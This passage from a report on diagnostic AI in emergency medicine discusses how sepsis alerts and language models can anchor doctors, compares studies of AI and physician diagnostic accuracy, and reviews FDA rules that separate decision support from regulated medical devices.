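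Isabel did not noticeably lengthen the lists of diagnoses that doctors recorded either. Doctors gave no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the software and 78% without it. They may have considered Isabel's suggestions and ruled them out before the patient left the department. Every doctor discussed each patient with a consultant, who could have suggested diagnoses the doctor had missed.

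The trial excluded patients with immediately life-threatening illness and did not recruit people whose main symptom was breathlessness, so it is weak evidence about the woman with the embolism. But it shows the gap between written cases and practice.

### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

A commit-first design asks the clinician for a provisional diagnosis before revealing the AI's. In an emergency department, it could work like this:

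1. The software calculates its result and stores it out of sight.
2. The doctor examines the patient and records a leading diagnosis, one alternative and anything not yet checked.
3. The software reveals its result and points out where the two disagree.
4. The doctor keeps or changes the diagnosis, and the record stores both versions.

The woman's doctor might write "pulmonary embolism, possibly pneumonia" and then see the sepsis flag. The flag would give him a reason to look for infection, but he would not have started from it. The two stored answers would also let the hospital measure how often a flag changes a doctor's mind and whether the change is for the better.

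The extra step takes little time once the doctor is with the patient. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the AI came second and 631 when it came first. Six of 43 physicians, all in the AI-second group, did not follow the instructions, and excluding them widened the gap from 57 to 92 seconds. Their session was supervised, which suggests that busy emergency staff would also stray from the steps, and some might type "sepsis" just to unlock the AI's answer.

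A small study, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that writing something first can lead clinicians to examine the AI's answer more closely. In the study, 12 clinicians used a chatbot on two complex cases, mostly to make treatment decisions. They usually looked up facts and skimmed the rest. One was searching for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay", which shows how clinicians can use an AI that speaks second to confirm their own decisions.

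The last five participants had to write a note to a specialist that summarised the case and asked a question, then use the note as the prompt. They checked whether the AI had understood the main problem and criticised the order of its recommendations. But the researchers also guided these five more closely and did not measure whether their decisions were better. The note had to include a question but not necessarily a diagnosis, so the result supports writing before consulting the AI more than it supports committing to a diagnosis first.

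### Showing evidence for and against each possibility

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed "evaluative AI" in 2023 as an alternative to software that recommends an answer. The clinician chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software sets out the evidence for and against each one without recommending any of them. The clinician can then add a hypothesis or look for missing evidence and repeat the process. Sokol and colleagues argue for a similar approach to childhood sepsis, in which software would show several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each.

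For the woman with the undiagnosed embolism, the display might look like this:

| Finding | Sepsis from a chest infection | Pulmonary embolism | Worsening heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 38.1 °C | For | Compatible | Weakly against |
| Pulse 112 | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Sharp pain on breathing in | Compatible | For | Against |
| Nearly clear chest X-ray | Against | Compatible | Against |
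| Left calf | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | Not yet examined |

The pulse helped to trigger the sepsis flag, but the table shows that it does not separate the three conditions. The doctor's next step is to check for the swelling listed in the last row. Once he finds it, it counts strongly for an embolism and against heart failure.

Miller's paper was a proposal, not a trial. Everett's system included a similar display, which listed the physician's and the AI's diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Both groups could see it, so the trial cannot show whether the display helped. In Rahdari's study, clinicians liked diagrams that showed which antibiotics the AI had ruled out and why, but nobody tested whether the diagrams improved their choices.

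Another risk of this design is that doctors may anchor on the software's evidence instead of its diagnosis. If the doctor never proposes embolism, the table may have no column for it. The software can also get a finding wrong. One physician in Everett's trial noticed that GPT-4 had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 37.6 °C. In a patient with suspected sepsis, that mistake could put a false entry in the "for" column.

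### Suggesting the test that would reduce the uncertainty

SepsisLab, Zhang and colleagues' prototype from the previous section, suggests which missing tests to run. As a simplified example of how it chooses them, suppose it estimates a 30% risk, but the patient's lactate and white cell count are both missing.

The software first calculates how much a lactate result would change the estimated risk, which is now 30%. If there is a 40% chance that the lactate will be high, which would raise the risk to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will be normal, which would lower the risk to 10%, the average is still 30%. The software then does the same for the white cell count, which is equally likely to be high or normal and would change the risk to 36% or 24%. The lactate would move the estimate by 20 or 30 points and the white cell count by only 6, so the software suggests the lactate first.

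This gives the doctor something to do before settling on an answer. If the software also estimated the risk of embolism, examining the legs would rank high because the result could change that estimate a lot. Sokol and colleagues describe a broader version that would show how a patient's condition might develop under different test results.

SepsisLab's effect on diagnosis is still unknown. Rahdari's participants disliked percentages. One said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence", and others wanted a clear choice. An emergency display might therefore work better if it led with "lactate would help most" and showed the numbers beside it in smaller type.

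### Are doctors more receptive later in the visit?

Alerts seem to work better after a doctor has a working diagnosis, but the reason is uncertain. In *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, Born, Schwarz and colleagues reviewed 83 studies and counted how often each kind of tool did what its designers wanted.

| Kind of tool | Before a working diagnosis | After a working diagnosis |
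|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | 6 of 20 outcomes (30%) | 35 of 40 outcomes (87%) |
| Tools that staff choose to open | 8 of 9 outcomes (89%) | 1 of 5 outcomes (20%) |

Born and colleagues suggest that doctors are overloaded with information early in the visit, so they ignore alerts and look things up when they need to. Later they have less to process and can respond to an alert, but they seldom look things up because they think they already know the answer.

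The studies did not measure receptiveness directly, and early and late alerts served different purposes. Late alerts mostly prompted doctors to reconsider an order, such as a drug dose or an unnecessary scan. Early alerts were meant to identify sick patients, and researchers often judged them by deaths or length of stay, which are much harder to change than an order. The review also gave weak and strong studies equal weight.

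Several early alerts sped up treatment for sepsis or heart attacks, and others succeeded by limiting the request to one action, such as a lactate test or blood cultures. Alerts with several requests at once tended to fail. An early prompt should therefore contain only one request. A reminder about embolism, such as "Legs not yet examined," may be more effective just before the doctor signs the sepsis orders, when the plan can still change.

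### Which outputs can wait?

A sepsis alert is meant to reach staff before they suspect sepsis. If it always waited for a doctor to record a diagnosis, it would do nothing for a patient in the waiting room whom no doctor has seen. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output suits a radiologist who already has the scan open much better than a triage nurse with 30 people in the queue.

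Part of the answer is to separate urgency from diagnosis. At triage, software can prompt staff to see the woman soon and repeat her vital signs without telling them that she may have sepsis. The table extends this separation to other outputs, but no trial has tested it.

| Output | Can it wait for the clinician's own view? | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shock | No | Immediately, with sepsis named among the possible causes |
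| Request to see a patient soon | No | At triage |
| Broad, unranked list of causes | No need to wait | Before the doctor sees the patient, if there is time to read it |
| Sepsis flag or score without shock | Yes, up to a limit | When the doctor records a provisional diagnosis, or after 30 minutes |
| Suspected clot on a CT | Partly | Move the scan up the queue immediately, but mark the clot after the radiologist's first read |
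| Warning about a treatment, such as fluids for a dialysis patient | Yes | When someone orders the treatment |

Holding back a sepsis flag puts septic patients at risk when staff have not recognised their sepsis. In the earlier example of 1,000 emergency patients, 182 trigger an alert, including 20 with unrecognised sepsis. Staff would see the alerts for those 20 later, say by an average of 25 minutes.

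Holding back the flag benefits patients who have a condition other than sepsis. Suppose, as in the trial outlined earlier, that 2% of flagged patients have an embolism and that a visible flag raises the share staff initially miss from 20% to 30%. If holding back the flag prevented all the extra misses, it would prevent about 0.36 missed embolisms among the 182 flagged patients, or one for every 55 septic patients whose alert came 25 minutes later.

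That would be a bad trade-off for patients in shock, but it could be reasonable for patients without shock, since the international guideline allows time to investigate them. It would be more reasonable still if the delay also kept clinicians from missing heart failure or pancreatitis.

If patients in a crowded department typically wait two hours for a doctor, the 30-minute limit means the flag will nearly always appear before the doctor has formed a view. The triage nurse could record a first impression instead, but the doctor would then read it before seeing the patient, just as the Veterans Affairs doctors read about heart failure before seeing theirs.

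## If AI diagnoses better than physicians, is it still a mistake to anchor on it?

Doctors may be right to give an AI's diagnosis a lot of weight if the AI is more accurate than they are. On this view, training them to resist the software would harm patients. This argument became harder to dismiss in April 2026, when *Science* published a comparison of an OpenAI model with physicians on real emergency patients.

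### The Boston emergency cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The o1 model and two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI. The table shows how often a list included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

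| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right or close for 51 patients, while the two physicians were right or close for 42 and 38. By admission, the model led the better physician by only two patients, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

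The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they worked from the same text as the model without meeting the patients. The study therefore does not show how the model would have done against the doctors who treated these patients. Every patient in the sample was also ill enough to be admitted to the hospital.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the earlier preprint (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes what the model was given. At triage, it received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, urgency rating and means of arrival, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. Later inputs added test results and the treating doctors' own reasoning. The model's diagnoses were therefore never independent of the staff's judgment. If a nurse had written "sepsis" for a patient with an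 embolism, that error would have been part of the model's input.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stressed in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department. That is an advance on written cases, which someone has usually tidied up.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and researchers do not appear to have repeated the Boston comparison with a newer model. Newer models do well on written cases, however. In June 2026, Nadkarni, Omar and colleagues, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, gave 21 short multiple-choice cases to clinicians and to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models together chose the right diagnosis 99.1% of the time and the clinicians 86.3%, but the clinicians did better when a case included a single misleading detail.

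Some comparisons show no clear gap. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians correctly diagnosed 92% of emergency cases and three versions of ChatGPT 97% to 99%, but the researchers did not consider this clear evidence that the AI was better. Because both got nearly all the cases right, the results are weak evidence of which is better at hard ones.

### When deference pays

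Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients.

| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the doctor | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The doctor is right for 70 patients when he works alone. If he always follows the AI, he is right for 80, so deferring is better than working alone. If he could always tell which of them was right, the total would be 90. A doctor who anchors on the AI misdiagnoses the 10 patients whom only he would have diagnosed correctly, while one who ignores it misdiagnoses the 20 whom only the AI would have.

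No doctor can always tell whether he or the AI is right, so in practice it matters how well he chooses when to disagree. Let *h* be the share of the 10 "only the doctor" cases in which he keeps his own answer, and *f* the share of the 20 "only the AI" cases in which he keeps it.

correct diagnoses = 80 + 10*h* − 20*f*

If he holds out in seven of the ten cases and four of the 20, he is right for 83 patients. If he holds out in half of each group, he is right for only 75, fewer than if he had copied the AI. With these numbers, holding out helps only if he is more than twice as likely to do it when he is right as when he is wrong.

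Results from a virtual urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles come close to that two-to-one ratio. Benson (2025), in *AI outperforms physicians in telemedicine, Israeli researchers say*, reports that a panel of doctors rated the recommendations of an AI and of the clinic's physicians in 461 visits. The panel rated the two equally in 68% of visits, the AI higher in 21% and the physician higher in 11%. But the physicians could see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers did not know how much the physicians relied on them. The AI also made no suggestion in about one case in five, when its confidence was low. The patients had common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms.

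Deferring to an accurate AI becomes anchoring when a doctor fails to revise its estimate in light of new evidence. Suppose an excellent model reads the breathless woman's triage record and gives an 80% chance of sepsis, 10% of embolism and 10% of something else. Her doctor has good reason to accept those figures. He then finds her left calf swollen. If that sign is ten times as common with an embolism as with the other conditions, the chance of an embolism rises to about 53% and the chance of sepsis falls to about 42%. If he still treats her for sepsis alone, he has anchored, however accurate the model is, because its estimate did not account for the swollen calf.

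### Why average accuracy does not settle one patient's case

Harrison points out in *AI in the Emergency Department* that the AI in the Boston study did not see how breathless or frightened patients looked, examine them or speak to their families. The two physicians it was compared with lacked this information too, so its lead over them is weak evidence that it would outperform a doctor at the bedside. The AI also depends on what staff record. If doctors examined patients less carefully because the AI had already given an answer, their notes would contain fewer findings, and its later answers could get worse.

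Average accuracy also counts every error equally. In the example of 100 patients, the AI makes 20 errors and the doctor 30. Suppose a missed embolism does as much harm as 20 mistakes about minor illness. If three of the AI's errors are missed embolisms and the rest are about minor illness, its total harm is 17 + 60 = 77. If only one of the doctor's errors is a missed embolism, the doctor's total is 29 + 20 = 49, so the less accurate doctor does less harm.

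It is unclear whether real models have this weakness. In a separate test on 18 virtual cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses doctors must not miss that appeared on the triage list. The median for an early version of o1 was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for physicians. The model's advantage in overall accuracy may therefore not extend to the most dangerous conditions.

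Recent models seem to recommend too much care more often than too little. According to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*, six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrongly advised against needed care in 0.6% of responses and recommended clearly unnecessary care in 5.4%. The scenarios came from a campaign against low-value medicine, so they are weak evidence about emergencies. But in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur cautioned about his own results that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that could harm the patient.

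Most sepsis flags come from tools much narrower than o1. A sepsis detector estimates the risk of one condition and cannot identify pulmonary embolism, so a language model's success with a whole list of diagnoses is no reason to trust the detector. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, estimate that covering all of diagnosis with such narrow tools would take 50,000 to 150,000 of them, and that those already cleared cover less than 1%. Their total is very rough because it counts subtypes, stages of disease and differences in equipment separately. Still, a department with software for sepsis and embolism has no equivalent for most of the other conditions that make people breathless.

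Toma and Yusupov also argue that population statistics cannot give the certainty needed to make a decision about one patient. That is true, but doctors don't have certainty either, and their judgement also rests on previous patients. The argument is stronger for unusual patients, because a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on someone who differs greatly from the people in its training data. A doctor may notice that difference.

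### One misleading detail

Language models can also give a striking detail too much weight. Nadkarni and colleagues wrote two versions of each case, differing only in one added detail that pointed to a less likely diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the intended answer is a respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, which suggests malaria.

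The researchers tested 47 clinicians, including some medical students, and 22 models. The table shows how the two groups did on the 21 cases that both answered.

| | Chose the misleading diagnosis, without the detail | Chose it with the detail | Correct with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 39.0% |

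A doctor misled by the detail could easily have taken the AI's answer as confirmation. Even if the doctor's errors and the AI's were unrelated, one of the three newest models would have given the same wrong answer as the doctor about six times in ten.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. Across all 100 cases the models answered, the three newest models chose the misleading diagnosis 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it, a much smaller increase than in the 21 cases the clinicians saw. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so that they could test all 22 models in the same way.

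The scoring is also a poor match for emergency medicine. Choosing malaria counted as an error because it was not the most probable diagnosis, but a doctor should test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even if a respiratory infection seems more likely.

Instructions greatly affected how often the three newest models chose the misleading diagnosis. When told to prioritise how common each condition is and to treat vivid details with caution, they chose it 25.6% of the time in the 100 cases with the detail. When told to avoid missing rare or serious illness, they chose it 73.5% of the time. An emergency department might well prefer the second instruction, since a missed embolism can kill, but it would then need to read the AI's answer as a condition to rule out rather than as the most likely diagnosis.

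The misleading details tested in this study did not include a sepsis flag. A flag could plausibly mislead a language model that reads the patient's record, because it would be part of the model's input.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's mistake

Doctors can also mislead the AI by telling it what they think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of AI, made up of eight models, some at several reasoning settings. Each version first analysed the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One set of lists came from experts and included the correct diagnosis, while the other was misleading and left it out.

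On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after seeing an expert's list and 5.4 points less often after seeing a misleading one. The drop after a misleading list varied widely by model. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting had no drop. More reasoning did not consistently help the Claude models.

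Showing the AI a doctor's view is not necessarily good on balance, despite the larger gain. When the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, the AI added no new diagnosis by repeating it. A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases the models did worse after seeing the list.

In the example with 100 patients, the doctor is wrong about 30, and the AI alone catches 20 of those. If giving it the doctor's view lowered its accuracy on those 30 by 5.4 points, it would catch about 18. With GPT-4o's loss of 29.8 points, it would catch about 11. Even a doctor who always chose correctly between the two answers would then be right about only 81 patients instead of 90.

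The models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians grade the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. Most of these repetitions were inconsistent across runs. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only advice that appeared in more than half the runs, the average repetition rate across all models fell from 32.1% to 5.3%.

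A simpler precaution is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In the three models the researchers tested, this restored accuracy lost to misleading lists without losing the benefit of good ones. A doctor who types "I think this is sepsis, but I'm not certain" may therefore get a more independent answer than one who types "sepsis". Keeping the doctor's view out of the prompt until the AI has answered, as in the commit-first design, avoids the problem altogether.

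### GPT-4 alone and doctors with GPT-4

The most uncomfortable result for defenders of medical judgement still comes from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted its answers unchanged.

The trial's scores measure more than whether the diagnosis was correct, however. According to Brodeur and colleagues, who reused the cases, the marking scheme gave points for three possible diagnoses, findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A model that writes out every relevant finding can outscore a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis but writes less. The trial also used only six cases. An early version of o1 scored 97% on them, but even its 20-point lead over unaided doctors fell just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9).

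Five other cases tested decisions about treatment and further care. GPT-4 scored 42% on these and doctors with access to it scored 41%, so copying its answers would have gained them almost nothing. The early version of o1 scored 89%. Doctors who had learned from GPT-4 that AI advice on treatment was mediocre would have been wrong about a model released the following year, so how much doctors should defer to AI can change faster than their habits do.

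Physicians using AI can score almost as high as the AI alone, as those who saw its analysis first did in Everett's trial. That AI had instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, whereas the doctors in the 2024 trial had to decide for themselves what to ask GPT-4. Poor use of the tool, rather than a general reluctance to accept its advice, could explain much of the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it in the 2024 trial.

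### SHAKED in a working department

SHAKED, a system built on several large language models, is one of the few such tools that researchers have evaluated in a working emergency department. It runs at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, where it combines patients' histories with new test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and alerts doctors to patients who may deteriorate. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports a four-week early-stage pilot. The researchers concluded that SHAKED could be integrated safely, but clinicians used it steadily less during the pilot.

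The decline in use suggests that neglect may be a bigger problem than over-reliance, at least for a tool that doctors can choose to ignore. Doctors may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, found the advice too obvious or lacked time to read it. But the decline does not rule out anchoring among doctors who kept using the tool. Four weeks is also a short time to find rare harms, such as an embolism missed because the system suggested something else.

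The hospital's account is much more favourable. In Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), the developers say SHAKED gets patients admitted an hour sooner and cuts waits for specialists by 25 minutes. Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed it, describes a young woman whose face had rapidly become paralysed on one side. The team was preparing to treat her for a stroke when SHAKED flagged a complex dental procedure she had had two weeks earlier. A specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation.

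In that case, the AI seems to have freed the team from its existing anchor. But if the dental history had been a coincidence, the same alert could have delayed treatment for a stroke. Successes chosen by a developer cannot show how often alerts help or harm in these ways. Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department* lists a larger Rambam study that is meant to compare the system's recommendations with diagnoses and outcomes in up to 20,000 patients. Because the study is observational, it will be better at measuring the AI's accuracy than its effect on doctors.

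### More deference, or a better division of labour?

There is a strong case for doctors to defer more to a general diagnostic model when it has all the relevant facts. They then have no special information to justify overruling it, and if they overrule a more accurate model at random, they will be wrong more often. In Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the head of one medical AI company says it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to use leading models for second opinions, but even he is asking them only to consult the AI, not to obey it.

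In ynet's *בני אדם טועים יותר*, a Hebrew article published in partnership with his hospital, Shelly says that humans err far more than machines, but he still wants the software to deliberately leave gaps in the reasoning for the doctor to fill. One of his reasons is that people lose skills they stop using, as drivers do with navigation apps. However, doctors may make mistakes when filling gaps that the AI could have filled correctly.

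He also says that radiologists who disagree with an automated chest X-ray reading already have to explain why. A similar rule in emergency departments would make doctors name the finding behind their disagreement. But tired doctors will agree with the AI if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph. Asking for one supporting finding whether doctors agree or disagree would be fairer, though it would take more time.

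A better division of labour would give the doctor the jobs the AI cannot do, such as examining the patient, noticing what is missing from the medical record and deciding which risks are acceptable. The doctor's disagreement deserves most weight when it is based on information the AI did not have. If the doctor only weighs the same recorded facts differently, the AI's judgement probably deserves more weight, provided it has been more accurate than the doctor on similar patients.

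For the woman with the embolism, the doctor should add the swollen calf to the record and run the model again. If it now favours an embolism, the disagreement is over. If it still favours sepsis, he should order the CT scan anyway, because the scan can nearly settle the question in a way that the model's average accuracy cannot. Sepsis has no equally decisive test, so disagreements about it are harder to resolve. A hospital that recorded these disagreements and the final diagnoses could at least learn whether its doctors or its software were right more often.

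## Where do regulators draw the line between a suggestion and a diagnosis?

In the United States, the line depends mainly on what data the software uses and how quickly staff must act on its output, and less on how cautiously the output is worded. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that detects sepsis and sends alerts as a medical device, and it makes no exception for an alert that only asks staff to consider sepsis.

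Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device, but its developer usually needs FDA's permission to sell it. The makers of TREWS obtained that permission in May 2026. If decision support falls outside the device definition, hospitals can start using it without prior FDA review.

### Four conditions for escaping device rules

Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need FDA's permission. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

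1. **Data:** it does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. **Information:** it displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

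Software that looks for embolisms on CT scans fails the data condition because it analyses images, so it is a device even if it only produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A sepsis flag based on one set of vital signs at triage can meet the condition, because the FDA doesn't generally regard isolated readings as a pattern. Software that tracks hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect a patient's decline does not meet it.

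### What counts as a recommendation

FDA uses "recommendation" to mean output that may influence a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. Software does not meet this definition if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". "Sepsis" and "start the sepsis bundle" would both fail, while a list of possible diagnoses or tests can pass, even if the software ranks them.

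The status of a softer flag is less clear than it used to be. In its previous guidance, FDA (2022) counted a risk score, or a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a specific output, so "Vital signs match a sepsis risk pattern" would have failed. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, FDA has since deleted that passage but has not said that such outputs now pass.

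FDA also deleted its explanation for preferring lists to single answers. In 2022 it had argued that people who see a single answer are more likely to accept it and less likely to look for other information, which is close to premature closure. The evidence for preferring lists is mixed, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list.

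### When software may show only one answer

FDA still considers that software giving a single answer fails the recommendation condition. But since January 2026, the agency has not intended to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can withdraw this leniency later more easily than if it had reinterpreted the law.

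One of the FDA's examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show several diagnoses, or only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and a professional must review and finalise the result. Software that showed only "sepsis" for the breathless woman with an undiagnosed embolism would not qualify, because embolism and heart failure are both realistic explanations for her symptoms.

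The difficulty is that the software has to determine which alternatives are improbable. Suppose it puts her chance of an embolism at 2% because her record contains no leg exam. It might then show only sepsis, even though seeing embolism on the screen could have prompted the doctor to examine her legs. Neither Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nor National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) found an explanation in the guidance of how to decide that only one option is appropriate.

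FDA pairs its examples of leniency with similar software that it would still regulate. In three of the pairs, the main difference is urgency.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would still regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
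| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

### Time pressure still counts

Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition. FDA recommends that software meet this condition by identifying its inputs, explaining in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and pointing out missing or unexpected data. A clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check any of this. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias because people can't adequately consider other information.

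In its January changes, FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the section on recommendations to the section on independent review. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) instead reports that FDA removed the discussion, and concludes that "walking back these factors" widens the range of software that can avoid device status.

The 2022 guidance considered time pressure under both conditions, so urgent software already failed the independent-review condition. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that time pressure was "still a consideration" for independent review. Hardian Health also says in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) that it is wrong to think urgent software can now escape regulation.

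FDA's editing probably added to the confusion. It issued the revised guidance on 6 January, and two days later National Law Review pointed out that the section on recommendations still referred to time-critical decisions. FDA deleted that reference in the 29 January version. Someone who saw only the deletion could easily have mistaken it for a further relaxation.

FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation, when only one is appropriate, does not help developers of sepsis alerts. It excuses software only for failing the recommendation condition. If a decision is too urgent for a clinician to review the basis for the recommendation independently, the software is still a device, even when there is only one appropriate answer.

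FDA's list of software that it regulates as devices names sepsis directly. It includes any function that analyses a patient's medical information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Other entries cover software that:

- identifies a possible heart attack from reported heart tracings and blood tests
- indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre
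- assesses the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates an antidote.

Pulmonary embolism is not on the list, but a live version of PE Nudge would seem to fit the sepsis example, because it would flag patients at risk of a life-threatening condition.

FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington notes, so a developer has some room to argue that a sepsis prompt for patients without shock isn't urgent, because the international treatment guideline allows up to three hours to investigate them. But FDA's sepsis example doesn't distinguish patients with shock from those without it, and a prompt at triage reaches a nurse who has only minutes for each patient.

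Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the evidence behind the rule. FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper, and doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. A newer study by Rosbach and colleagues gives FDA some support, since its pathology experts relied more on the AI when hurried.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore: a result that must not stand alone

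The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, in April 2024. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood results, into a score for the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians must not use it as the sole basis for diagnosing sepsis.

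The tool works like a laboratory test that a clinician orders. It is not meant to monitor patients continuously or send alerts, and it is only for patients in whom staff already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It therefore cannot help a patient whose sepsis nobody has suspected, but it also won't prompt a triage nurse to think of sepsis with an alert she didn't request.

Each score falls into one of four categories. The table shows how FDA's summary interprets each category and how many patients in it had sepsis in the validation study.

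| Category | Interpretation | Patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sepsis unlikely | 7 of 232 (3.0%) |
| Medium | Sepsis possible | 20 of 157 (12.7%) |
| High | Sepsis likely | 101 of 276 (36.6%) |
| Very high | Sepsis very likely | 23 of 33 (69.7%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the "sepsis likely" category did not have sepsis. A doctor who took the phrase literally would overestimate the risk and could understandably stop looking for other causes too soon. The percentages give a better idea of how much doubt remains, although the figure for the highest category comes from only 33 patients.

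Everyone in the study had a blood culture ordered, so the results avoid one form of double counting described earlier. A "high" result has a likelihood ratio of 2.09. If the woman's doctor had ordered cultures and put her chance of sepsis at 20%, a "high" result would raise it to about 34%, which is still not "likely". Even 34% is probably too high, because the score uses the temperature and pulse he has already considered.

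The ImmunoScore's screen shares some features with the rewritten prompt in an earlier section. It lists the measurements that raised the score, those that lowered it and those that were missing. A normal platelet count, for example, might appear as a reason to doubt sepsis. But the inputs are demographics, vital signs and blood tests, so a swollen calf would not appear.

The validation study used data already collected from patients to test how well the score identified sepsis. It could not show whether doctors who see a "high" result stop looking for an embolism. FDA's authorisation is therefore evidence only about the score's accuracy.

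### Software that may reorder scans but not diagnose

The FDA has a separate legal class for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. It defines this software as identifying or prioritising time-sensitive images but providing no information from its analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist must still read every scan, including those without an alert.

FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* gives part of the regulation, which requires developers to test the algorithm's accuracy and its effectiveness at triage, for example by showing that specialists review prioritised images sooner. Neither test would reveal whether a radiologist finds the marked clot and then overlooks a pneumonia.

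Triage is hard to separate from diagnosis when an alert arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan, as nearly all alerts did in the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. The alert can then influence only how the radiologist reads the scan. An orange warning beside a highlighted artery may legally be a notification, but a radiologist could easily take it to mean that a pulmonary embolism is present.

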